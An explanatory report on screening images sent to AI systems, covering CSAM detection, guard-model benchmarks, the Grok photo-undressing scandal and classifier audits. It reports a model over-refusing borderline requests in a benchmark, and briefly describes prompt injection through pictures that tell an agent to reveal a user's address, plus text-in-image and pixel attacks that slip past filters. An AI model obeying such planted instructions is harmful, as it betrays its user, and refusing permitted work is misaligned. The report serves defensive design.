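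That is fewer than two reports a day, and Anthropic's 859 images come to between two and three a day. Meta's services were sending about 28,000 reports a day at the end of 2025. A company with Runway's volume can have a person look at every flag, which would be much harder for Facebook. Low counts don't prove that little abuse takes place, because Anthropic's figure includes only known images and none of these totals includes what the software missed.

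### Google and Meta as suppliers

Google and Meta provide several of the tools that other AI companies can use in their gates. OpenAI recommends Meta's PDQ for hashing images, YouTube's CSAI Match for recognising known abuse videos, and Google's Content Safety API for finding new CSAM. The Content Safety API gives images a higher priority for human review if they are more likely to be abusive. This suits a platform with a queue of reviewers, but an input gate has to turn that priority into an immediate decision, so its operator needs to choose and test a threshold.

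A company that provides a tool to others may not run it on uploads to its own AI models. Outside tests can at least show how those models respond. *A Safety Report* tested two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, on a public set of risky prompts called T2ISafety. Their safe rates were 52% and 40%, respectively, and both performed very poorly on violent and disturbing content.

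The two generators also failed in different ways. Google's model tended to alter a risky prompt and draw a milder picture. Seedream tended to block the request or, when its filters failed, produce something highly toxic or disturbing. At the same failure rate, the milder failures would do less harm, so the rate alone doesn't show which design is better. Google's 52% and OpenAI's 99% aren't comparable either, because the prompts, rules and graders were different.

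### What developers can use

A developer who builds an app on someone else's model has to do part of the screening. OpenAI holds developers responsible for what their users do. If it finds someone trying to upload or create CSAM through an app, it notifies the developer, who can ban that user. If a pattern of abuse continues, OpenAI bans the developer.

Developers can send OpenAI a "safety identifier", a stable code for each user, with their requests to keep one offender from disrupting access for an app's other users. OpenAI advises making the code by hashing the user's email address or username, so that the company doesn't receive the person's name.

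For general harms, the easiest check to add is omni-moderation, OpenAI's free classifier, which scores images only for sexual content, violence and self-harm. It gives no score for illicit content to a photo of a handwritten recipe for explosives. Developers can partly fix this by extracting the writing and submitting it as text, much as KidsNanny's second stage does, but that won't help with a drawing of an explosive device.

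The most serious limit is that the sexual/minors category applies only to text, when a developer might assume from its name that it detects child abuse images. OpenAI warns that the model is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. To detect known images, a developer needs both hashing software and a list of hashes, and some suppliers offer only one of the two. The Tech Coalition can give eligible companies a PhotoDNA sublicence, and NCMEC supplies hash lists. The Internet Watch Foundation's Image Intercept, a matching service for eligible small businesses and startups, needs little technical skill to set up. ROOST has connected its free review tool to hash matching, Google's classifier and OpenAI's new one.

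The published accuracy figures for omni-moderation are also for text only. OpenAI issued the document containing them in June 2026, but the tests date from the model's release in September 2024. The tests measure the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the classifier's average precision as its threshold moves from catching almost none of the harmful text to catching all of it. A perfect classifier scores 1. Omni-moderation scored 0.950 for sexual text and 0.875 for violence, but only 0.747 for illicit advice, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment.

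These numbers don't measure how the model handles a photo of a wound, and they don't predict its precision on an app's own text, where violations are usually much rarer. A developer who plans to block images automatically should first run the model on the app's own images without acting on its results, as Meta does with new classifiers.

### Open guard models

A developer can also download a guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4 or Google's ShieldGemma 2, and run it privately. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProGuard* that existing guards are weaker on pictures because they learned mostly from text. To correct this, the team trained a guard on about 87,000 examples, split almost evenly between text, images, and images with text.

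The researchers then compared the guards' F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. The text column shows the average of seven tests, and each of the other columns shows the result of one.

| Model | Text requests | Images with text | Images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGuard, 7 billion parameters | 90.0 | 88.4 | 74.3 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 89.8 | 80.5 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 76.0 | 73.7 |
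| GPT-4o mini | 91.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 85.4 | 44.5 | 55.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 85.7 | 41.9 | 0.0 |

The models score within six points of each other on text, but both versions of Llama Guard fall far behind with images. Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 of zero on images without text means that it didn't correctly flag a single violating one. A developer who compared only the text scores would barely notice this gap.

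ProGuard had an advantage on the image tests because some of its training data came from the same two collections. Yu and colleagues removed near-duplicates, but ProGuard had still learned each collection's style and criteria for what counts as unsafe. Its lead over the others would probably shrink on unfamiliar pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, which are general models rather than guards, did about as well as ProGuard on images alone.

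The middle column may also fail to measure false alarms. It uses a collection called BeaverTails-V, and the researchers note that all of its requests are unsafe. They added harmless examples for training. If they added none to the test, a guard that flagged everything would score 100, and the scores would depend only on recall. Llama Guard 4's 44.5 would then mean that it caught about 29% of the harmful requests, and ProGuard's 88.4 that it caught about 79%.

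Detecting that an item is unsafe is easier than identifying which rule it breaks. Llama Guard 4 identified the correct rule for about 10% of unsafe images with text and 7% of unsafe images alone, while ProGuard did so for 58% and 30%. A wrong label matters if the service uses it to choose a response, such as offering crisis support for self-harm but refusing outright for weapons. With errors this common, it would be safer to use the guard's flag and have a stronger model choose the category.

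The comparison includes an older ShieldGemma that can't read images, but not ShieldGemma 2. NVIDIA's compact guard can't be placed in the table because its developers used different tests. ProGuard writes about 52 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, which is few for a reasoning guard.

### Which moderation methods the companies have borrowed

The table compares the three companies whose own descriptions of their gates appear above. "Not stated" means the company's description doesn't mention the method, though the company may still use it. Google, Meta and xAI are not in the table, but that isn't evidence that they lack these checks.

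| Method | OpenAI | Anthropic (mostly as of May 2025) | Runway (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching of uploads | Yes, for CSAM | Yes, for CSAM, on its own services | Yes, for CSAM |
| Classifier for new CSAM | Yes | Not yet in place | Yes |
| Classifier on the text of requests | Yes | Yes | Yes, for attempts to create CSAM |
| Stronger second check | Yes, a safety reasoning model | Yes, for text about weapons | Not stated |
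| Check on finished images | Yes | Not needed, as Claude produced none | Not stated |
| Human review | After a classifier flags possible child abuse | Not stated for images | Every flagged item |
| Account penalties | Warnings, pauses and bans | Warnings, suspensions and bans | Permanent bans |
| Sharing signals through Lantern | Yes, since late 2026, according to Newsroom America | Not stated | Not stated |
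| Published error rates for uploads | For its new CSAM classifier | Not stated | Not stated |

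## What if the image is harmless and the request makes it harmful?

A photo of a woman at a bus stop breaks no rule, and neither does the question "Where does she live?" Sent together, they could help a stalker find her. A gate that checks the picture and the question separately would pass both.

Platforms have met some versions of this problem. An input gate has to deal with four cases:

| Case | Example | Had platforms met it? |
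|---|---|---|
| The image is itself forbidden | A known abuse image | Yes |
| Image and text are each acceptable but harmful together | The woman at the bus stop | Partly, in memes and captions |
| The image carries written words that are the real request | A photo of a handwritten note, sent with "Please answer this" | Partly. Platforms read the writing in memes and screenshots, but their software didn't answer it |
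| The image carries instructions for an AI agent that reads it | A product picture that tells a shopping agent to reveal the user's address | No |

When an image is itself forbidden, the request hardly matters, so hash matching and classifiers work much as they do on a platform. In the other cases, whether the model should answer also depends on the request. This is the main limit of the comparison with image moderation, because platforms built most of their tools to give each picture a single verdict.

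### Hateful memes in 2020

The best-known attempt to tackle harmful combinations of image and text on a platform dates from 2020, when Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook published *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, a collection of about 10,000 memes with a public competition. In their mild example, the caption "love the way you smell today" becomes an insult when the picture shows a skunk.

The researchers paired many of the hateful memes with a harmless one that had either the same caption on a different picture or the same picture under a different caption. A classifier that reads only the caption or only the picture can't distinguish two memes that share it. For example, a text-only classifier must give two memes with the same caption the same score, so if only one is hateful, it gets exactly one of them right. It can do better than guessing only on memes that have no partner with the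 same caption.

Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Classifiers that used only the image were right about 52% of the time, the one that used only the text 59%, and the best of Facebook's own systems that used both 65%. People were right 85% of the time, and the competition's winner about 73%.

Detectors have improved since. A common measure is how often a detector scores a random hateful meme above a random harmless one. Facebook's best system did this 71% of the time, and the competition winner did so 84.5% of the time. In *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2024), Mei and colleagues reached 87%. But the collection has been public for six years, so newer models may have been trained on it.

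A meme is also easier to judge than an editing request, because the moderator can see the finished meme, while a filter that runs before an image editor has to predict what the model will make.

### Grok and other people's photos

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photos with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Independent. SpaceDaily quotes short requests that users typed, such as "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes". Most of the source pictures were ordinary photos that people had posted online, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Grok then published the altered pictures from its own X account.

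Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, each estimated how many were sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives CCDH's sample figures.

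| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated number | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

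CCDH's broad definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither estimate measures how many pictures were made without consent, since some users altered photos of themselves, as Musk had. But many people clearly hadn't agreed. One woman replied to a sexualised picture of herself, saying she had given no permission and demanding that it be deleted.

The estimate for children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH also used AI to help classify the images, and if it wrongly put one image in 1,000 into this category, 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, which is firmer than the evidence supports. Even a count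 several times lower would be appalling for eleven days.

On 8 or 9 January, X restricted image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of pictures without judging the content of any request. On 14 January, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X barred all users, paying or not, from using the account to put real people into revealing clothing, and Grok would refuse to generate such pictures at all where they were illegal.

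These changes left two gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions also didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still there.

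### What each kind of check would have caught

The table shows the likely verdicts of three simple gates, each instructed to block sexualised edits of real people. These verdicts are reasoned guesses, because nobody has published such a test on the Grok requests.

| Photo and request | Image-only filter | Text-only filter | Joint judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague in office clothes, "remove her clothes" | Passes | Flags | Flags |
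| The same photo, "put her in a bikini" | Passes | May flag | Flags |
| The same photo, with a vaguer request to the same end | Passes | Passes | May flag |
| A shop mannequin, "put her in a bikini" | Passes | May flag, wrongly | Passes |
| The user's own photo, "put me in a bikini" | Passes | May flag, wrongly | Flags, perhaps wrongly |

An image-only filter would have caught almost none of this, because the photos were ordinary. But it could have protected children if xAI had banned all edits of their photos, as OpenAI did at first in ChatGPT. If all 23,000 pictures started from photos of real children, enforcing that ban with the 97% recall of OpenAI's child classifier would have cut the number to about 700.

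A text-only filter would probably have stopped many of the worst Grok edits in the first days, because the requests were blunt. "Remove her clothes" is suspicious with almost any picture. The Grok case is therefore weaker evidence for judging the image and request together than it may seem. Users would later have changed their wording, though, and the filter would have had to become stricter, blocking more people who wanted to dress a mannequin or a cartoon character.

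Judging the image and the request together helps most with this second stage. The gate can detect that the picture shows a real person and assess what the edit would do to her, whatever words the user chose. The leotard example suggests that the policy should depend on whether the edit exposes or sexualises a real person, not on a list of garments.

An output check would also have been useful. The New York Times used one AI model to find the women in Grok's pictures and another to classify the pictures as sexual or not, and people checked a selection of the results. The article links to OpenAI's moderation guide, so the second model may well have been OpenAI's free omni-moderation classifier. If it was, a check that any developer can add would have flagged a large share of the pictures before Grok posted them. But a picture of an adult in a bikini can look like a holiday photo. To detect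 the harm, the output check would have to compare the picture with the original, in which the woman was wearing a coat.

OpenAI introduced its combined analysis of prompts and uploaded images with ChatGPT Images 2.5, eight months after the Grok scandal, but the system card gives no score for it. The closest figure is for a mixed category that includes compromising pictures of real people, religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards. In that category, 1.64% of adversarial prompts to the Sunburst model resulted in a forbidden picture, compared with 2.08% for Images 2.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

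### What regulators have found so far

No regulator in Britain or at EU level has yet ruled on the Grok edits. The British regulator opened a case against X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. Three weeks later, according to a timeline from Digital Policy Alert, it decided that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this case. It then announced an audit in which its researchers would try X and Grok from their own accounts.

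According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), by 14 October Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had issued no provisional finding. It had also found that some pornography stayed visible to accounts that hadn't passed an age check. X fixed this problem, which wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

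The European Commission's investigation was also still undecided at the start of December. Vergnolle read the three yearly reports in which X had to assess the risks of its service and found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item". She also writes, citing internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Understaffing may therefore explain as much of the failure as the difficulty of the problem does.

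### Scores for each input alone and for both

Benchmarks from 2025 suggest that judging an image and its text together is hard even for models that read each well. The clearest is *VLSU* (2025), by Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple. People labelled how harmful the image, the text and the combination were in 8,187 pairs of real-world images and text. With these labels, the researchers could separate pairs with one obviously harmful half from pairs that were harmful only in combination.

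When either the image or the text gave a clear signal, the eleven models in the test were right more than 90% of the time. When they had to combine the two to reach the right label, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. In 34% of the errors on image-text pairs, the model had judged the image and the text correctly when it saw them separately, so better separate classifiers wouldn't have fixed those errors. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the test and may do better.

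The tests of SHIELD, the gate that adds advice to the VLM's prompt, give a different kind of evidence. Ren and colleagues drew 100 examples from each of five collections. Averaging their figures over the five VLMs they used gives these shares of harmful answers:

| Collection | Where the harm lies | Without SHIELD | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | In openly harmful wording | 12% | 3% |
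| MM-SafetyBench | Partly in the picture, which the question refers to | 56% | 44% |
| SIUO | Only in the combination | 64% | 58% |
| FigStep | In words written inside the picture | 59% | 65% |
| Flowchart | In a diagram | 76% | 72% |

The VLMs gave harmful answers far less often when the wording was openly harmful than when the request relied on the picture. Qwen 2.5, for example, gave harmful answers to 1% of the AdvBench requests and 78% of those in SIUO. The five collections cover different subjects, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

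SHIELD helped much less in the cases that matter here. On SIUO, harmful answers fell for three of the five models and rose for the other two. According to the paper, SHIELD reliably detects the unsafe content in FigStep's pictures, yet harmful answers to FigStep became slightly more common. This may be because the VLM does not always follow the advice. With LLaVA 1.5, adding rules for the specific category did not reduce harmful answers (71%, against 68% with no gate). When the prompt also included an explicit instruction to block, reframe or forward, they fell to 56%. If a gate detects a dangerous combination, it seems safer to stop the request in software than to ask the VLM to refuse.

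A longer procedure didn't do much better. In *Agentic Moderation* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025), SHIELD examines the request, the VLM drafts an answer, a second model evaluates the draft, and a third explains what to correct before the VLM tries again. According to the abstract, successful attacks fell by 7% to 19%, but harmful answers didn't fall on every model. They fell by 15 and 8 percentage points on the two LLaVA models, stayed the same on Qwen 2.5, and rose from 6% to 23% on Llama 3.2.

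The two papers also report different results for SHIELD by itself. Both give the same starting rates for Llama 3.2, but the rate of harmful answers with SHIELD was 12% in one and 26% in the other. A gate whose results can vary this much between two set-ups by the same team needs testing in the exact form an operator will run.

### Words inside the picture

Some people write a harmful request inside the picture so that a filter on their typed words won't catch it. A gate can extract the words from the image, as KidsNanny does, but it should then check them together with what the user typed. For example, a note that reads "two cups, then stir" could be harmless or harmful depending on what the user asks about it.

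Text extraction works less well on diagrams, because it leaves out the arrows, which carry part of the meaning. Ren and colleagues found that VLMs tended to describe a flowchart instead of answering the question about it, which happened to limit the harm.

The gate should also examine the same version of the picture that the VLM will receive. If the gate shrinks a photo to save time and the VLM receives it at full size, the gate may miss small print that the VLM can read.

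Some people alter an image's pixels so that the model reads something a person wouldn't notice. Defences include smoothing the picture, hiding parts that seem irrelevant to the question, and replacing the picture with a written description. All of these discard detail that a user might need, such as the small print on a medicine bottle, so an operator could use them only on pictures that already look suspicious.

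### Instructions for an agent

A picture may contain instructions addressed to the AI agent that views it, and the user often didn't choose the picture. For example, an agent that books a hotel opens web pages, and the pictures on them may contain such instructions. This case has no precedent on platforms. The software that screened posts on a social network never followed instructions it found in a picture, so platforms had no reason to look for them.

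Checking the user's request is useless here, since the request is honest. Flagging every picture that contains an instruction wouldn't work either, because many ordinary pictures do, such as a photo of a parking sign showing where to pay or a screenshot of a manual showing which button to press. The gate has to check whether the words in the picture would make the agent do something the user hadn't asked for, which is a different kind of joint judgement about the image and the request.

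Even a good check will miss some of these pictures, so the agent also needs limits on what it can do. If it must ask the user before it sends a message or spends money, a missed instruction does much less harm. Companies also shouldn't count such a picture against the account that sent it. Platforms normally penalise the person who uploads a forbidden image, but here the user is the intended victim.

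### Why judging both together costs more

A platform that has judged a picture can reuse the verdict for every copy. A joint verdict applies only to one picture paired with one request, so the gate has to check again when the user asks something else about the same photo.

Long conversations make this worse. Suppose a picture takes v tokens (the units in which a model reads its input), each turn adds t tokens of text, and the conversation has n turns. Separate checks read the picture once and each turn once, or v + n × t tokens. A joint check that rereads everything at each turn reads

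n × v + t × n(n + 1) ÷ 2.

If the picture takes 1,000 tokens and each of 10 turns takes 200, the separate checks process 3,000 tokens in total and the joint check processes 21,000. An operator can avoid some of this processing by storing intermediate results from earlier turns, but must still run the joint check after each new message.

When a check takes a lot of compute, the usual remedy is a cascade, which runs lightweight filters first and uses the larger model only on what they pass along. Cascades work badly when the harm comes from the image and the request together. The lightweight filters would give low scores to both the photo of the woman and the question about where she lives, so the larger model would never check them.

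A better first stage would look for neutral facts instead of violations. One small detector could check whether the picture shows a real person, and another whether the request concerns clothing or the body. Neither fact is suspicious alone, but the gate could forward requests with both to a check that examines the image and request together. If 5% of edit requests met both conditions, the detectors used 2 units of compute per request and the joint check used 100, the average would be 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7 units per request. Like Walmart's routing of product photos, this method would find only the combinations that somebody had thought of.

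### Doctors, teachers and journalists

Judging the image and the request together should prevent some false alarms. A nude photo with a question about a rash looks much less suspicious than the photo alone. But it also creates new false alarms, because the gate can now flag an image and a request that are each harmless on their own.

A chemistry teacher photographs the school's storeroom and asks which bottles must never be stored next to each other. A journalist sends a picture of a metal fragment from a bombed street and asks what weapon it came from. A doctor sends a picture of an injury and asks how it was probably caused. Somebody with bad intentions could send the same picture with nearly the same question. Separate filters for images and text would often let both people's requests through, but a joint gate, which screens the image and the question together, has to decide whether to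 allow them.

Most of the people the gate stops will be honest, because harmful users are rare. If one in 1,000 people who send such combinations of image and request means harm, and the gate stops 90% of the harmful users and 5% of the honest ones, it stops around 55 honest users for each harmful one.

Palaskar and colleagues measured how hard it is to make such a system less strict. With one set of instructions, Gemini 1.5 refused 62.4% of borderline requests that it should have answered. Different instructions cut this to 10.4%, but also cut refusals of unsafe requests from 90.8% to 53.9%. The change made the model answer more requests of both kinds, but improved its ability to tell them apart only slightly, if at all.

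Asking users about their profession doesn't help, because anyone can type "I am a doctor". Once people learn that the phrase works, those who mean harm will use it as often as doctors do, and it won't help tell them apart. It is usually better to consider what harm someone could do with the answer. An explanation of a rash is harmless whoever reads it. The teacher can get a list of which chemicals to keep apart without a description of what they would produce. No claim about a profession could justify editing a stranger's photo to remove their clothes.

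### Consent and identity aren't in the pixels

The same photo and request can be harmless or abusive, depending on who sends them. A woman might upload a photo of herself to see how she would look in a swimsuit before buying it. Her former partner might send the same photo and request to humiliate her. Judging the image and request together can't distinguish these cases, because the difference is whether she consented, which is settled outside the conversation.

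The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that make intimate pictures of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers general tools as well as those built for the purpose. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it extends to systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures against such pictures. These measures include safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*), so it isn't yet settled how much checking the law will require.

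The law requires consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", as Mantzarlis (2026) quotes it in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. The biggest undressing sites mostly ask users to tick a box saying they have it. Nine of the ten most visited sites were still reachable in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. To avoid violating anyone, Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. No site rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude picture for free. The test can't prove what would happen with a photo of a real person, but a site with a working consent check should have rejected a realistic picture submitted without evidence of consent.

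Face recognition could establish whether a photo shows the account holder. But the company would have to collect its users' face data, which is a serious intrusion, and a match would help only people who edit photos of themselves. Face recognition can't show that a friend in the photo agreed to editing, or to this particular edit. A classifier can estimate whether someone looks like a child, but it can't establish their age.

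The practical answer is to refuse the whole category, as X eventually did for Grok's public account. Under the cost rule, this makes sense even if most users are honest, because a sexualised picture of someone who never agreed does far more harm than a refused edit. Some legitimate users will lose out, such as shops that want to show swimwear on their models. A company could serve them through a separate agreement and have staff check the models' written consent before accepting any photos.

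## How can anyone tell how well an image filter works?

A company can measure fairly easily how often its filter's flags are right, because reviewers look at many of the flagged images anyway. Measuring how many violations the filter misses is much harder. Those images are scattered among millions of acceptable ones, and reviewers don't see them unless the company pays for a search of the unflagged images.

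A company can instead test the filter on images whose correct verdicts it already knows. But a test set usually has a far higher share of violations than real traffic, which inflates precision, and its images may be easier or harder to judge than the ones users upload. Most companies can't legally hold a test set of child abuse material, so the KU Leuven researchers had to measure PhotoDNA on celebrity portraits.

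Outside tests are therefore rare. REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online harms, evaluated five government-funded prototypes for detecting abuse material in encrypted messages. Its *Evaluation Report* describes this as the first independent public evaluation of its kind that the centre knew of. In April 2026, Tech Policy Press called it an open secret of child safety that "no one can say how well those algorithms work".

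### The first model card for a CSAM classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a CSAM classifier and published a model card for it. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it does badly. Developers publish them for most kinds of AI model, but according to ROOST nobody had published one for a CSAM classifier before.

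Without a card, a buyer may not even know what kind of classifier a product contains. Tech Policy Press describes two kinds. Some developers train classifiers on confirmed abuse images. Others avoid holding such images by combining a nudity detector with an age estimator to flag pictures that seem to show a naked child. This combination can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. It would probably also flag the photos Mark took for his son's doctor, since they showed a naked child.

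OpenAI's classifier is of the first kind. Rodriguez and colleagues report that a partnership with NCMEC let OpenAI train and test it on access-controlled data from past cases. The card also covers the removal of duplicates, which matters because abuse images often come in series. If pictures from the same series are in both the training data and the test, the classifier may pass the test by recognising the bedroom instead of the abuse.

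Even without duplicates, a test on past cases may overstate recall. The images are in the collection because somebody found them, often with older software. If that software tended to miss a certain kind of image, the test set will contain few examples of it, and a new classifier can miss that kind too with little effect on its measured recall.

Choosing the launch version by its test score can also inflate that score. Suppose ten versions of a classifier all have a true recall of 85%, and the developer tests each on 500 abusive images. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 87.5% on average, and the developer will launch that version and report that score. In practice, versions of the same model make similar errors, so the inflation is smaller. The developer can avoid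 it by testing the chosen version again on images that played no part in the choice. The card has a section on how OpenAI selected the launch version, and it reports both an offline evaluation and an online one on live traffic.

### The same catch from about half the flags

In the evaluation on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. (In September 2025 that tool was Thorn's classifier, so the comparison may be with Thorn's.)

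If the old tool flags N images and A of them are abusive, its precision is A ÷ N. The new classifier flags 0.52 × N images, and A of them are abusive, so its precision is

A ÷ (0.52 × N) = 1.92 × (A ÷ N).

This agrees with OpenAI's statement, reported by Newsroom America, that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, including the same 200. Precision would rise from 20% to 38%, and reviewers would look at 320 private pictures that broke no rule instead of 800.

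The factor of 1.92 puts an upper limit on the old tool's precision, although it doesn't give the precision of either tool. The new classifier's precision can't exceed 100%, so the old tool's can't have exceeded about 52% on these images, which means that at least about 48% of its flags were false alarms.

The comparison gives even less information about recall. Both tools have the same number of abusive images to find, so if they find equally many, their recall is equal. OpenAI could establish this without knowing how many abusive images there were. But equal recall might mean that both tools find 95% of them or that both find 40%.

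There is a way to estimate the missing number from the overlap between two filters, which ecologists use to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry marks. If one filter finds n₁ violations, another finds n₂, and m are the same images, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Suppose two classifiers each find 100 abusive images, and 80 of those images are found by both. The estimated total is 125. Together they found 120, so about 5 got past both. If only 50 were found by both, the estimated total would be 200, and about 50 would have got past both. An operator that already runs two classifiers can get this estimate by reviewing both sets of flags. The method assumes that the classifiers miss images independently, but they usually miss some of the same kinds of images, and then the true number of misses is higher than the estimate.

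### What OpenAI's partners measured

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and each reported a different measure. At fal, which hosts image and video generators for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which measures precision only for the highest scores. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The other flags weren't necessarily wrong, because bans also depend on invideo's rules. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which measures recall on one type of content.

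Fal's figure is the most useful for deciding what to do with a flagged image. With the invented numbers used earlier for new CSAM, a 72% chance of a violation is easily enough to refuse the image and send it to a reviewer. That is just short of the 75% needed for a suspension and far short of the 99% needed for a report. (Some of the other 28% may still have been illegal, such as abuse images already on a list.) So OpenAI seems right to give the classifier only to organisations that can review what it flags.

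Other services shouldn't expect 72% precision. If abusive images were ten times rarer on a service than at fal and the classifier otherwise behaved the same, precision would fall to about 20%. ROOST says the card explains why precision on stored test images can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. A service that hosts family photos would have to measure its own precision before planning how many reviewers to hire.

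### More misses when the child is Black

The card's most troubling result is a difference between racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed abusive images tagged as Black two and a half to four times as often as those in the other groups.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 84.5% and 61.3% recall. The smallest set that can give 61.3% is 31 images, with 19 flagged. A classifier with a true recall of 84.5% would flag 19 or fewer of 31 images well under 1% of the time, and the probability would be even lower with a larger set.

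A single recall figure for all images would have hidden the problem. If one image in ten were tagged as Black, and recall were 61.3% for those images and 87% for the rest, overall recall would be 0.1 × 61.3% + 0.9 × 87% = 84%, which looks unremarkable.

Rodriguez and colleagues think the disclosure advances child safety, because an organisation that knows about a weakness can plan around it. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. They aren't wholly disinterested, since one of them, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, whose review tool OpenAI connected to the classifier at launch. They caution that the gap will appear in real use only if the test set resembles real cases, and that US racial categories don't measure how people look. A classifier trained on other data, such as the British police's database of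 abuse images, would probably perform differently.

A buyer who rejected OpenAI's classifier because of the gap could end up with a worse one, since no other developer has published comparable figures. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* describes research involving the University of Bristol which found that existing CSAM detection tools often do worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds.

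An operator can't easily correct the gap alone. A lower threshold would catch more abuse in every group but also produce more false alarms. Lowering it only for Black children would require software that guesses each child's race, and that software would make errors too. Retraining on the reviewers' decisions could make the gap worse. If the classifier flags fewer of the abusive images of Black children, reviewers confirm fewer of them, and the next version has fewer to learn from. The extra training images have to come from another source, such as police investigations that began with a victim's report.

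ROOST adds that the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children. Detection matters particularly for these children because they can't tell anyone what happened to them.

Publishing a classifier's average results over thousands of images is very useful to the people who choose and run it, and gives an attacker very little help with any particular picture. Tech Policy Press defends publishing weaknesses on the grounds that offenders find them anyway and that a safe system shouldn't depend on hiding them. That argument doesn't justify openness in every case, because a score shown after each attempt would help someone alter a picture until it passed.

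### Auditing images that the filter passed

To measure misses directly, a company has to take a random sample of the images that passed and have people look at them. Suppose the true share of violations among passed images is q. The chance that a random sample of n images contains none is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a sample of n images would have less than a 5% chance of containing no violations at a violation rate of q, a company that finds none can rule out that rate with 95% confidence. The borderline rate is q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3 ÷ n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. If reviewers find no violation in 30,000 randomly chosen images, the rate is therefore below 3 ÷ 30,000, or 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

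The table shows what reviewers could establish from larger clean samples. It assumes that each image takes five seconds to review and that the service passes 10 million images a day.

| Clean sample | Rate is below | Reviewing time | Missed violations still possible per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 42 hours | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 417 hours | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 4,167 hours | 10 |

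A limit of 1 in 10,000 is probably good enough for a rule against mildly violent pictures, and one reviewer can do the work in about a week, but that limit is nearly worthless for CSAM. Microsoft's scans in 2024 identified 2.7 items per million as CSAM. At that rate, a random sample of 30,000 unfiltered items would contain no CSAM about 92% of the time, so a company would very likely pass the audit even with its filter off.

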